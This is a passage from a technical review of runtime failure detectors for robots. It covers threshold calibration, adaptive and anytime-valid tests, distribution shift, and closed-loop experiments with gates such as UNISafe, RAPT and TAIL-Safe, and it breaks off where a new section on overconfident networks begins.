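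A single threshold for the whole run, which Römer and colleagues call simple but conservative, can also miss abnormal scores. Suppose the score reaches 10 whenever a robot grasps a cup and stays around 2 while it carries the cup. The threshold has to be above 10, so a score of 9 during the carrying phase raises no alarm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) instead varies the threshold over the run, so it could be 11 during the grasp and 3 afterwards. That works only if the robot keeps to the expected timing. If it reaches the cup a few seconds late, the threshold may already have dropped to 3, and a normal score of 10 triggers a false alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the constant threshold because changed conditions can alter the robot's speed.

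Huang and colleagues tried both. The varying threshold cut their detector's false alarms from 2.5% to 0%, but it also cut the share of failures caught from 95.6% to 87.5%. For a score based on the entropy of proposed actions, the varying threshold raised false alarms from 0% to 17.5% and lowered detection from 29.4% to 10%.

### A bound on false alarms only

Conformal calibration sets the threshold using successful runs under familiar conditions, so its false-alarm guarantee applies only to such runs. The guarantee does not limit how many failures or novel hazards the detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers would get the same one after the same calibration.

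Huang and colleagues' experiment shows how wide the gap can be. They tested on four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue, with 80 successful and 320 failed runs. Their own score uses a world model that learns how the camera image normally changes after a series of commands. The score measures how far the observed image departs from that normal pattern. They calibrated each score below on the same successful runs, with the same 5% target.

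| Score | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| World-model score, wrist camera | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| World-model score, fixed camera | 0% | 46.2% |
| Random network distillation, wrist camera | 2.5% | 42.2% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 2.5% | 32.2% |
| Spread of the world model's predictions, wrist camera | 0% | 4.1% |

Every score in the table met the false-alarm target, yet the detection rate ranged from 4% to 96%. Even moving the camera halved the detection rate. An engineer told that a monitor has a guaranteed 5% error rate should therefore ask whether that means false alarms or missed detections.

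A small shift in the threshold can also matter a great deal. In Seo and colleagues' simulated driving task, raising the threshold did far more damage than lowering it by the same amount. The calibrated threshold produced a safety monitor that recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When the threshold was 0.3 higher, the monitor recognised only 43% of unsafe states. When it was 0.3 lower, the monitor recognised 96% of unsafe states and 85% of safe ones.

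### How many runs a guarantee needs

The position *k* can't be larger than *N*, because there are only *N* peaks to choose from. This sets a lower limit on the false-alarm rate that the method can guarantee:

*α* ≥ 1/(*N* + 1).

With 50 calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 1/51, or about 2% of runs. If the designer sets a lower rate, even the highest calibration peak is too low to serve as the threshold. Only an infinite threshold meets the guarantee, so the gate never intervenes.

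| Guaranteed false-alarm rate per run | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.5% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

A thousand runs may take an afternoon in simulation, but on a real robot someone has to reset the scene each time, confirm that the run succeeded, and repeat all the runs if the policy or the detector changes. Designers who want a very low false alarm rate on real hardware therefore often have to set the threshold without enough runs to guarantee that rate.

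### RAPT, a monitor for a humanoid robot

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, used this approach for the Unitree G1, a humanoid whose policy issues 50 commands a second. Unnecessary stops are disruptive for a walking robot, so they aimed for false alarms in no more than 0.5% of runs.

RAPT learns the normal readings of the robot's joint and body sensors from simulation. At each step, a recurrent network (which keeps a memory of earlier steps) reconstructs the current readings and estimates how much each should vary. The score for each sensor channel is the negative log-likelihood of its reading, which is high when the reading is improbable under the network's estimate. One check takes 1.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between commands.

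The monitor sounds the alarm if any single channel, or the average over all channels, exceeds its own threshold. Munn and colleagues set each channel's threshold at its highest score in the calibration data plus five standard deviations, and the threshold for the average at its highest score plus three. They chose this rule over conformal calibration because a humanoid has many channels that each need a threshold, and because rare but harmless spikes determine the result when the permitted false-alarm rate is so low. The added margin prevents false alarms from spikes somewhat larger than any in the data. Its size rests on an assumption about how large harmless spikes can get, and no theorem limits the false alarms if that assumption is wrong.

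Setting a separate threshold for each channel turned out to be the most important design choice, because a fault in one wrist may affect only a few sensors and barely change the average across all channels. If one of 100 channels rises from 1 to 50 while the rest stay at 1, the average rises only to 1.49.

Munn and colleagues tested RAPT in simulation on four tasks, including walking, dancing and throwing, with 15 kinds of disturbance. With false alarms fixed at 0.5% of runs, RAPT detected between 67% and 75% of the disturbed runs, depending on the task. The next-best monitor, a recurrent autoencoder, detected between 30% and 44%. At this false-alarm rate, even RAPT missed at least a quarter of the disturbed runs.

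On the real robot, the researchers set the thresholds from three one-minute runs. They tested them on 15 normal runs and 63 with problems such as pushes, collisions, extra weight and motor faults. RAPT, combined with a simple check that each reading was within its usual range, detected 56 of the 63 and raised one false alarm. The autoencoder used for comparison detected 18 and raised two false alarms.

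Fifteen normal runs are too few to check a target false-alarm rate of 0.5%, because one false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 32%. The alarm came during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run, ten times as long as each of the three runs used to set the thresholds. Conformal calibration on those three runs could not have guaranteed a false-alarm rate below 25%.

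### Thresholds that adapt during operation

If conditions change after calibration, the designer can let the threshold adjust to them. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a rule for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies it to the prediction errors of a robot's world model.

Let *a* be the target share of steps on which the score may exceed the threshold. The rule keeps a working rate *a*ₜ that starts at *a*, and it sets the threshold at step *t* so that a share *a*ₜ of past scores lies above it. After each step, it updates the working rate:

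*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *r* · (*a* − *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 if it did not, and *r* is the step size. With *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, every exceedance lowers the working rate by 0.045, which raises the threshold. Every step without one raises the working rate by 0.005, so nine quiet steps cancel one exceedance.

After *T* steps, the share of exceedances differs from *a* by at most

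(max(*a*, 1 − *a*) + *r*) / (*T* · *r*).

This bound holds even if new data don't resemble the old. Adding up the updates shows that the gap between the actual rate and the target equals (*a* − *a*ₜ₊₁)/(*r* · *T*), with *t* = *T*. If the working rate falls to 0 or below, the threshold becomes infinite, no score can exceed it, and the working rate climbs again. If it reaches 1, every score counts as an exceedance and the working rate falls. The working rate therefore always stays between −*r* and 1 + *r*, so the gap shrinks toward zero as *T* grows.

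With *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, the bound is 19/*T*. After 1,000 steps it is 0.019, so the share of exceedances lies between 8.1% and 11.9%. After 100 steps it is 0.19, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 29%. At 50 steps a second, 100 steps take two seconds, and many robot accidents are over by then. For an emergency lasting ten steps, the bound is 1.9, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

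A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold erratic. With *r* = 0.5, the bound after 100 steps falls to 0.028, but a single exceedance lowers the working rate from 0.1 to −0.35, which makes the threshold infinite for the next eight steps.

Even with the smaller step size, the rule can silence an alarm during a hazard. Suppose a gate intervenes whenever the score exceeds the adaptive threshold, and a hazard produces three exceedances in a row. The working rate falls from 0.1 to −0.035 and the threshold becomes infinite, so no score can trigger the gate for eight steps. This happens because the rule is designed to keep exceedances at 10% in the long run, whether or not they were justified.

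Cao and Bansal avoid this by making their safety filter more cautious when prediction errors are large. The adaptive number is the radius of a region around the predicted latent state, and the filter judges the robot's safety by the worst state in that region. Large errors widen the region, but Cao and Bansal limit the radius to a maximum that they calibrate in advance on whole runs.

Their guarantee for the combined method is fairly weak, so any case for using the filter has to rest on its test results. On the real robot arm, they set the long-run target to 20% and calibrated the maximum radius so that, in 75% of runs, no more than 25% of steps would exceed it. After 1,000 steps, or about 67 seconds at 15 steps a second, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that errors exceed the radius on no more than 47% of steps.

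### Tests that stay valid at every step

Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, however long it lasts and whenever the operator decides to stop. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* uses one to check a learned safety certificate. In a test, stopping the robot when the alarm went off reduced unsafe runs.

The test keeps a running total that starts at 1. At every step, it multiplies the total by a nonnegative factor whose expected value is at most 1 while everything is normal. The total then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and plays a game that is fair or worse. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. In general, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% per run, the monitor sounds the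 alarm when the total reaches 20.

In the barrier paper, the certificate gives every state a number that should not rise on average from one step to the next. The factor is

1 + *λ* · (change in the number),

where the monitor chooses *λ* (lambda) before it observes the change. With *λ* = 8, a rise of 0.05 multiplies the total by 1.4 and a fall of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.6. One rise followed by one fall leaves 0.84, so random fluctuation slowly reduces the total. Nine rises in a row bring it from 1 to just over 20 and set off the alarm.

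Accumulating evidence also delays the alarm. If earlier fluctuation has reduced the total to 0.01, the same steady rise takes 23 steps to reach 20. The paper offers a partial remedy, an alarm boundary that changes over the run. The designer can use it to make early alarms easier to trigger, but doing so raises the false-alarm bound.

This test needs no calibration runs, because the certificate defines what is normal. A novelty score comes with no such definition. To test one in the same way, a designer would have to use data from normal conditions to construct a factor whose expected value is at most 1 under those conditions. The designer would then again have to ask whether the data resemble the robot's later surroundings.

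### When light, ground or wording changes

Conformal guarantees depend on the calibration data resembling the data seen in use, and several experiments have measured what happens when the two differ. In *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025), sensors on a robot arm measure distance by timing reflected light, and a detector compares each measurement with a reference. Under the dim LED light used for the reference measurements, 2% of readings with nothing near the arm caused a false alarm. Moderate changes in brightness made no difference, but a bright halogen lamp, which gives off a lot of infrared light, raised the false-alarm rate sharply.

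*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) set the threshold at the 99th percentile of 2,000 normal scores, which should give false alarms 1% of the time. The measured rate was 1% on flat ground but reached 7% on rough ground.

Changed conditions can also cause misses. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested a failure detector that reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. They calibrated it under ordinary conditions, then added clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of failures a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a real robot running the policy π₀, the detector averaged 0.41 across nine threshold settings. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. That rule catches every failure, so the detector's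 lower score probably means it missed many.

Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with deliberate changes of scene and wording. Using these only to recalibrate the threshold raised the score from 0.41 to 0.45, while using them only to retrain the detector raised it to 0.58. Retraining also helped more than recalibration in their other three comparisons, though by smaller margins. A better threshold can't do much if the detector no longer separates good runs from bad ones. They say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee, and that the detector may still fail under changes they did not include.

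### Too few runs, or the wrong ones

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a threshold that was too strict. The researchers calibrated an anomaly detector on 70 normal observations, and for one policy it flagged most observations from changed surroundings. They suspected that the cause was the small sample combined with the very large number of values describing each image. They loosened the threshold by lowering the anomaly rate permitted under normal conditions from 35% to 20%. This was reasonable, but they did it after seeing the results, so the new threshold needs a test on fresh data.

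The false-alarm rate also varies with chance in training. Huang and colleagues trained their surgical detector four times from different random starting points. The rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, so their main model's 2.5% was somewhat lucky.

A large set of calibration runs can also give a bad threshold if the runs come from the wrong source. The designer already has human demonstrations to calibrate on, but a policy moves differently from a person. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the policy's successful runs had median peak scores 2% to 8% below those of the demonstrations, and in some cases the policy's scores varied much less. A threshold set from the demonstrations would have been too high for the policy and would have caused more misses.

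The gate itself creates another mismatch between calibration and deployment. Designers usually record calibration runs with the policy in full control. When the gate intervenes, the fallback moves the robot into positions that those runs may not include. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their guarantee can fail for this reason if the calibration data contain no recovery movements. One false alarm could then lead to others, because the robot's position after a stop is unusual.

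### When the learned variance hides the error

Many detectors, like S3Q's sigmoid gate, divide the prediction error by a learned standard deviation, so they can miss errors when that deviation is too large. For example, an error of 3 scores 3 if the deviation is 1, but only 1 if the deviation is 3.

The usual training method encourages this. For an error *e* and a deviation *σ*, the model minimises

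log *σ* + *e*²/(2*σ*²).

For an error of 3, this loss is 4.5 with a deviation of 1 and about 1.6 with a deviation of 3. The model can therefore reduce its loss by predicting better or by widening its deviation, and widening is often easier. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the deviation equals the error, which makes the score 1 however large the error is. Grinberg and colleagues suggest modifying the loss to give hard examples more weight and limiting how large the variance can become.

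Conformal calibration corrects for deviations that are too large everywhere. If every deviation is three times too large, the scores in the calibration runs are three times too small, and so is the threshold. Calibration doesn't help if the model widens its deviation mainly in unfamiliar situations, where the gate is most needed, because the calibration runs don't include those situations.

RAPT's score is less vulnerable because the negative log-likelihood includes log *σ*, which increases with the predicted deviation. The score is 1.6 for an error of 3 and a deviation of 3, compared with 0.5 for an error of 1 and a deviation of 1. The wide deviation still hides most of the error, since an error of 3 with a deviation of 1 would score 4.5. There seems to be no published measurement of how often this makes a robot's gate miss a hazard. Learning the variance improved RAPT's detection overall.

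### Drift and habituation

A robot changes even if its surroundings do not, as joints loosen and lenses collect dust. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the reasons its guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) warns that thresholds set on earlier data may no longer fit unless someone recalibrates them.

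Neither paper measured how fast this happens. As a small check, Munn and colleagues recorded half of their longer normal runs the day after calibration. RAPT raised only one false alarm in all 15 normal runs, so there was no sign of rapid drift, but one day is weak evidence about the effect of months of wear.

Regular recalibration keeps the threshold current, but it can make a growing fault look normal. If a gearbox wears out slowly and the designer recalibrates every week, each new set of calibration runs includes a little more wear, and the score may never cross the threshold. Even a single calibration session can hide a fault if the fault is already present.

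A detector that updates itself can adapt to a hazard much faster, as HTM's anomaly score does after a lasting change. Suppose the threshold is the 95th percentile of the last 1,000 scores, and a delivery robot's wheels begin to slip on a wet ramp. Once 51 of those scores come from the ramp, which takes about one second at 50 steps a second, the threshold is a score from the ramp. If the robot crosses often enough to keep ramp scores among the last 1,000, it may soon cross without any alarm, although the ramp is still as slippery.

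Researchers seem not to have measured this effect in a robot's gate. A designer can reduce the risk by pausing all updates during an alarm and learning only from runs that a person has checked. A fixed upper limit on the threshold, like the one Cao and Bansal place on their radius, would ensure that a high enough score always triggers the gate.

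## Do robots with such a gate fail less often in tests?

Calibration controls how often an alarm sounds under normal conditions. To find out whether the robot does better when the alarm can change its commands, researchers run the same task with and without the gate and count how many runs end in success, in failure, or with the task unfinished. These tests must be closed-loop because changing one command changes everything the robot does and observes afterwards. Recorded runs show only how well an alarm predicts failure when it has no effect on the robot.

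### Accurate alarms and useful gates

Two detectors can be about equally accurate and still lead to very different results. Seo and colleagues tested several versions of their safety filter, UNISafe, on a simulated car whose world model learned from camera images. Each version measured unfamiliarity in its own way and trained its own fallback. One used the variance of the ensemble's predictions, and another used how common a combination of state and command was in the training data. The balanced accuracies of these two versions in distinguishing safe states from unsafe ones were within about one percentage point of each other. But when the researchers let the fallbacks drive, the variance version kept the car safe in 94% of runs and the other version in 77%.

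The likely reason is that balanced accuracy averages two kinds of error, and only one of them, mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one, lets a car drive into danger. The variance version made that error on 3% of unsafe states. The other version made it on 12%, but recognised more of the safe states, which made up for it in the average.

The benefit of the uncertainty test also depends on which starting states are tested. In a variant with a round obstacle, Seo and colleagues picked out 181 difficult starting states, in which the car was heading for the obstacle but could still avoid it. UNISafe's fallback kept the car safe in 82% of these cases, compared with 63% for a filter without the uncertainty test. Across all roughly 10,000 starting states, the figures were 97% and 98%, so the test made no real difference on average. It also helped less as the training data included more failures.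 Without any failures in the data, UNISafe's monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, while the monitor without the uncertainty test did no better than guessing. After the researchers added 500 random runs, some of which ended in failure, both reached 0.97.

An alarm can be correct without preventing any harm. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, a disturbance added to a simulated oscillator invalidated its safety certificate. The monitor correctly raised an alarm about the certificate in 47% of a million runs, but none of the runs left the safe set, with or without a stop.

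### Failures that become unfinished tasks

UNISafe's largest test used a simulated robot arm with two cameras. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. A learned fallback took over whenever the ensemble's predictions differed too much or the predicted safety was too low.

Seo and colleagues ran the task from 1,000 random starting conditions. The policy, trained by reinforcement learning, failed in 41% of runs on its own. A filter that guarded only against the kinds of failure labelled in its training data reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. With UNISafe, successes rose from 58% to 72% and unfinished runs from 1% to 8%.

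The tests also included a second policy, trained to imitate 200 safe runs, and a harder setting with blocks of varying size, weight and friction.

| Policy and blocks | Failed, no gate | Failed, known-failure filter | Failed, UNISafe | Unfinished, no gate | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Imitation, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
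| Reinforcement, varied | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| Imitation, varied | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |

UNISafe cut failures by roughly half or more in every row, but how often the robot then finished the task depended on the policy. With the imitation policy and standard blocks, failures fell by 29 percentage points but successes rose by only 5, because most of the runs that no longer failed were left unfinished. The imitation policy failed more often with the known-failure filter than without a filter. Seo and colleagues explain that such a filter overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions and may therefore propose unsafe ones itself.

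Intervening more often did not reliably prevent more failures. UNISafe replaced 38% of the policy's commands, while a version that measured uncertainty by variance instead of the Jensen-Rényi divergence replaced 51%. That version failed slightly less often than UNISafe, in 18% of runs, but left 28% of runs unfinished. The main benefit of using the Jensen-Rényi divergence was therefore that the robot finished more tasks. Another filter, which was trained to rate unfamiliar actions pessimistically but did not measure uncertainty, replaced 55% of commands and still failed in 41% of runs, as often as the policy with no gate.

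The researchers also tested whether a policy could learn to avoid uncertainty by itself, which would make the gate unnecessary. They trained one with a penalty for entering uncertain states, and it failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe lowered the failure rate to 26%, and 33% of runs were unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also tested a physical Franka arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower and place them on top. The world model learned from 720 runs, of which 90 were failures. The researchers then replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, this time with a filter in place. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the known-failure filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

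The difference is large, but the test measures only how well the gate prevents collapses, not how much it hinders the task. Every recording had ended in a collapse, so a gate that froze the arm at the start would have got a perfect score. The recorded commands also can't adapt after the fallback has moved the arm, so the test gives little evidence of how many games a robot with UNISafe would finish. UNISafe did let 81% of the commands through, which suggests it was not simply freezing the arm. In a separate demonstration, a human operator could tilt and pull out blocks freely while UNISafe corrected erratic movements, but the researchers did not count successes.

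### A full stop

Stopping is a simpler fallback than steering with a learned policy, but it leaves more tasks unfinished. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* tests stopping on a simulated robot arm controlled by π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model. A barrier certificate gives each state a number that should not rise on average and is at least 1 outside the safe set, so a low number at the start means a low probability of ever leaving that set. If the number rises more than the certificate allows, an alarm makes the arm stop and lock its joints. The alarm therefore responds to something closer to surprise than to novelty.

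The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate, and put a wine bottle on a rack, each from ten starting states. The researchers injected six faults, which gave 180 faulty runs. Some faults rotated the arm's horizontal commands, so that it moved sideways or backwards instead of forwards. One of these also had a dead zone, in which small commands produced no motion. The other faults pushed the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

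| Fault (30 runs each) | Left the box, no stop | Left the box, with stop | Completed, no stop | Completed, with stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated by 90°, with dead zone | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push of 10 newtons | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Push of 25 newtons | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
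| All faults | 83 | 19 | 12 | 10 |

The stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19. The number of completed tasks fell by only two, but mostly because few runs with faults completed the task even without the stop. The number of runs that stayed in the box without completing the task rose from 85 to 151. The stop's drawback is clearest with the gentle push, where the monitor stopped the arm in 15 of the 30 runs even though no run with that fault ever left the box.

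The researchers also ran the arm 30 times without a fault. The monitor never raised an alarm, and the arm completed 26 tasks with or without it.

In some of the remaining 19 unsafe runs, the arm left the box before the monitor could gather enough evidence. With the strong push on the drawer task and two of the rotations on the bowl task, the arm often left within 35 to 39 steps, which is less than two seconds at 20 steps a second.

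The result also depends on the alarm boundary, which in this test started low and rose during the run. With this boundary, 19 runs left the box, compared with 40 for a constant boundary and 65 for one that started high. But starting low raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% of runs.

### Getting the task done after the alarm

Stopping a faulty robot keeps it safe but doesn't help it complete its tasks. In the same experiment, the researchers also compensated for the fault without changing the policy's network. They used a few extra runs to estimate how the fault distorted the arm's movements, then adjusted each command to correct for it. Completed tasks rose from 12 to 101 of 180, and the arm left the box in only one run.

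This repair suits the chosen faults because a rotation or a steady push distorts every command in nearly the same way, so a simple linear correction can undo most of the distortion. It would not help a robot that had dropped an object or lost its camera.

Stopping early also left less data for the repair. On the bowl task with commands rotated by 137° or 180°, the low boundary stopped the extra runs after 23 to 38 steps, and the corrected arm then completed 1 of 20 tasks. With the constant boundary, the extra runs lasted longer and the corrected arm completed 16 of 20.

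A robot can also try to recover during the run. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) combined a visual novelty detector with three recovery steps on two real robot arms. The novelty score is the distance between the features of the current camera image and those of the most similar image from normal runs. If the score is too high, the arm pauses for four or five seconds. If the anomaly persists, the arm shifts by a couple of centimetres. If that fails too, the arm returns to a starting position similar to those from which the policy has succeeded and tries again.

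One robot arm had to reach a door handle. The researchers blocked its view with a hand or an object, or started it where it could not see the handle. The policy failed in all 20 trials on its own and succeeded in 15 of 20 with detection and recovery.

The other arm used a pretrained policy to put a toy apple in a bowl. The researchers covered the camera, or covered, removed, overturned or shook the bowl, and ended each disturbance after 5 to 8 seconds. With these disturbances, the arm succeeded in 12 of 25 trials without the gate and 15 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without any disturbance, it succeeded in 14 of 25.

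At the door, pausing the arm led to success in only 3 of 48 attempts, shifting it in 3 of 45, and starting again in 9 of 42. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having another try rather than from the alarm. The door policy succeeded in only 64% of 25 trials even without disturbances, so a restart could also help in runs that would have failed without one. A comparison with a robot that restarts after a fixed time, without a detector, would show how much the alarm adds.

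The detector's errors also affected the outcome. On 467 labelled images, it caught 82% of the anomalous ones, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. That is roughly 28 false alarms on 371 normal images, or about one a second when it checks 15 images a second. Santhanam and colleagues noticed that many false alarms came from images blurred by the arm's movement. Most of the remaining failures at the door were collisions with the handle that the detector missed.

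### Steering by a safety score

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained a network to score the safety of each proposed action, with novelty as only one factor. The score predicts how bad the worst moment in the rest of the run will be, based on whether the scene resembles the demonstrations (the measure of novelty), whether the camera can see the target object, and how well the gripper is placed to grasp.

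If an action's score is negative, TAIL-Safe changes the action slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest. It repeats this up to ten times and halts the robot if the score is still negative. Training the network to recognize failure took about 500 runs per task in a realistic simulation, about 40% of which failed.

The researchers tested TAIL-Safe on picking up a sweet and on moving one to a bowl. They shifted the objects by up to 5 centimetres, turned them by up to 30°, and varied the robot's starting position. The policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 200 simulated runs and all 50 real runs of each task. The gate also shortened the runs from an average of more than 90 steps to about 80 or fewer. One of the baseline figures can't be an exact count, since 25% of 50 runs would be 12.5, but the improvement is far too large for this to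 matter.

Ahmed and Begum also found that a classifier can be good at detecting unsafe actions but bad at correcting them. They trained a simpler classifier to separate safe actions from unsafe ones and tested it on 480 recorded runs. Given one safe and one unsafe step picked at random, it ranked them correctly 98.7% of the time. But its output barely varied among unsafe actions, so it gave little indication of which way to change them. Using it to correct unsafe actions produced a safe action in only 6.9% of cases, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe. The researchers judged the corrected actions with a reference safety score instead of running them on the robot, which probably favours TAIL-Safe, their own method.

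On the same recordings, ranking the steps by how much five policies disagreed gave the correct order 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The policies tended to agree on the wrong action. According to the reference score, replacing an unsafe action with the average of the five policies' actions made it less safe and never produced a safe one.

### Beyond the tested disturbances

In most of these experiments, the designers chose the hazards, and the gate had already learned from similar ones.

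| Test | What caused the trouble | Did the gate's data include similar trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe, standard blocks | The policy's own mistakes | Yes, in 3,000 runs of the reinforcement policy |
| UNISafe, Jenga | Commands from runs that had ended in a collapse | Yes, 90 failed runs |
| Protective stop | Six injected faults | No, only fault-free runs and constructed unsafe states |
| Recovery at the door handle | Blocked views and bad starting positions | Yes, in the images used to set the threshold |
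| TAIL-Safe | Shifts of up to 5 cm and turns of up to 30° | Yes, over the same ranges |

The protective stop experiment comes closest to testing unforeseen problems, since the stop's certificate was not based on any of the faults. But the simulator gave the certificate exact positions and velocities, including the positions of objects, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. All six faults also disturbed the arm's movement directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about hazards such as a fragile object or a person nearby.

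Ahmed and Begum state that TAIL-Safe's predictions become unreliable when objects move further than they did in training, and they show examples in which it cannot recover. Even within the tested range, their simulation sometimes predicted success for grasps that failed on the real robot.

UNISafe has a similar limit. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar state and then meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. Otherwise the filter may behave unpredictably and even make a dangerous situation worse, because its fallback depends on the same world model. They therefore propose that the robot halt and ask for human help if even the fallback's action is too uncertain. In their Jenga examples, the robot kept working when the target block had a different colour and halted when the scene looked very different. They did not measure how often this rule works. A later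 study found a hazard that UNISafe missed.

Robots also run into problems far more often in these tests than most do in ordinary use, which makes the harm from false alarms look small. Suppose that one run in a hundred has a fault like those in the protective-stop experiment. In 1,000 runs, about ten would be faulty, and in three or four of those the stop would keep the arm from leaving the box. The experiment had no false alarms in 30 normal runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%, which would mean more than 90 needless stops in the 990 normal runs.

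## Why does the gate stay open when the model is confidently wrong?

A false alarm stops the robot for no apparent reason, so it is easier to notice than a miss, which gives no sign until something goes wrong. Some misses happen because the threshold is too high, and recalibration can fix those. In others, the novelty score stays low even though the model's prediction is wrong, and no sensible threshold would help. The cause may be how a network extrapolates, the details its encoder discards, the data that all the models in an ensemble share, or a policy that fails in familiar surroundings.

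### Confidence far from the training data

The simplest measure of uncertainty is a classifier's own confidence. Suppose a network labels the ground ahead of a robot as passable or blocked, and the gate intervenes when the network's confidence drops below 80%. The network computes a number called a logit for each label. With two labels, its confidence in the winning one depends only on the gap between the logits:

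confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this gap almost always grows without limit as an input moves farther from the data. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

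Because the number of regions is finite, the outermost ones extend to infinity. If you multiply an input by a growing number *β*, it eventually enters one of these outer regions and stays there. The difference between the two logits is then *c* · *β* + *d*, where *c* and *d* are constants. Unless *c* is zero, the gap grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. With *c* = 2 and *d* = 0, for example, the confidence rises as follows.

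| Multiple of the input *β* | Gap between logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |

Engineers often try to reduce a classifier's overconfidence by dividing all its logits by a constant. Hein and colleagues point out that this does not solve the problem, since dividing by five only raises the *β* at which confidence reaches 99.995% from 5 to 25. They also prove that another type of network, which computes its output from the distances to stored training examples, gives all labels nearly equal probability far from the data. Overconfidence far from the data therefore depends on the classifier's architecture.

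The theorem does not apply directly to a robot's camera, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training data. For images, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the version that made the network most confident, and trained the network to give all labels equal probability for that version. This lowered the network's confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets.

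*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) later reported that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and that their predictions often converge to a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes a limit at infinity, while the later paper describes a common tendency. But a constant output would not necessarily make a robot safe. For a policy that outputs speeds, the best guess without seeing the input is roughly the average speed in training, so a robot in thick smoke might keep moving at its usual speed.

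The theorem is also specific to ReLU, and many current networks use smoother units such as GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output kept growing in both directions, although a single GELU unit keeps growing in only one and flattens out in the other.

Methods designed to estimate uncertainty do not reliably solve the problem either. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six such methods on three synthetic datasets. All six gave reasonably accurate probabilities on ordinary test data. But none of the four based on deep learning, which included two kinds of ensemble, consistently showed higher uncertainty where training data were missing. The researchers warn against generalising beyond their three datasets.

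Accurate probabilities on familiar data are little evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar data. Suppose you have seen one example of a certain kind of input, and it was safe. An estimate that matches the observed frequency puts the chance that the next one is safe at 100%. An estimate that starts by treating every frequency as equally likely puts it at 2/3. After thousands of examples the two estimates are almost the same, so a test on familiar data can't show which method is overconfident when examples are few.

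One remedy is to measure the density of training data around the current latent state and treat low density as a lack of evidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) does this when predicting how single cells respond to interventions. It repeats an earlier proof that, under mild conditions, the evidence falls towards zero as the input moves away from the data. The proof relies on the same linear growth that inflates a classifier's confidence. As the input moves outwards, this growth carries its latent state far from all the familiar ones. The proof doesn't help if an unfamiliar input has a latent state close to the familiar ones.

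### Unfamiliar scenes with familiar latent states

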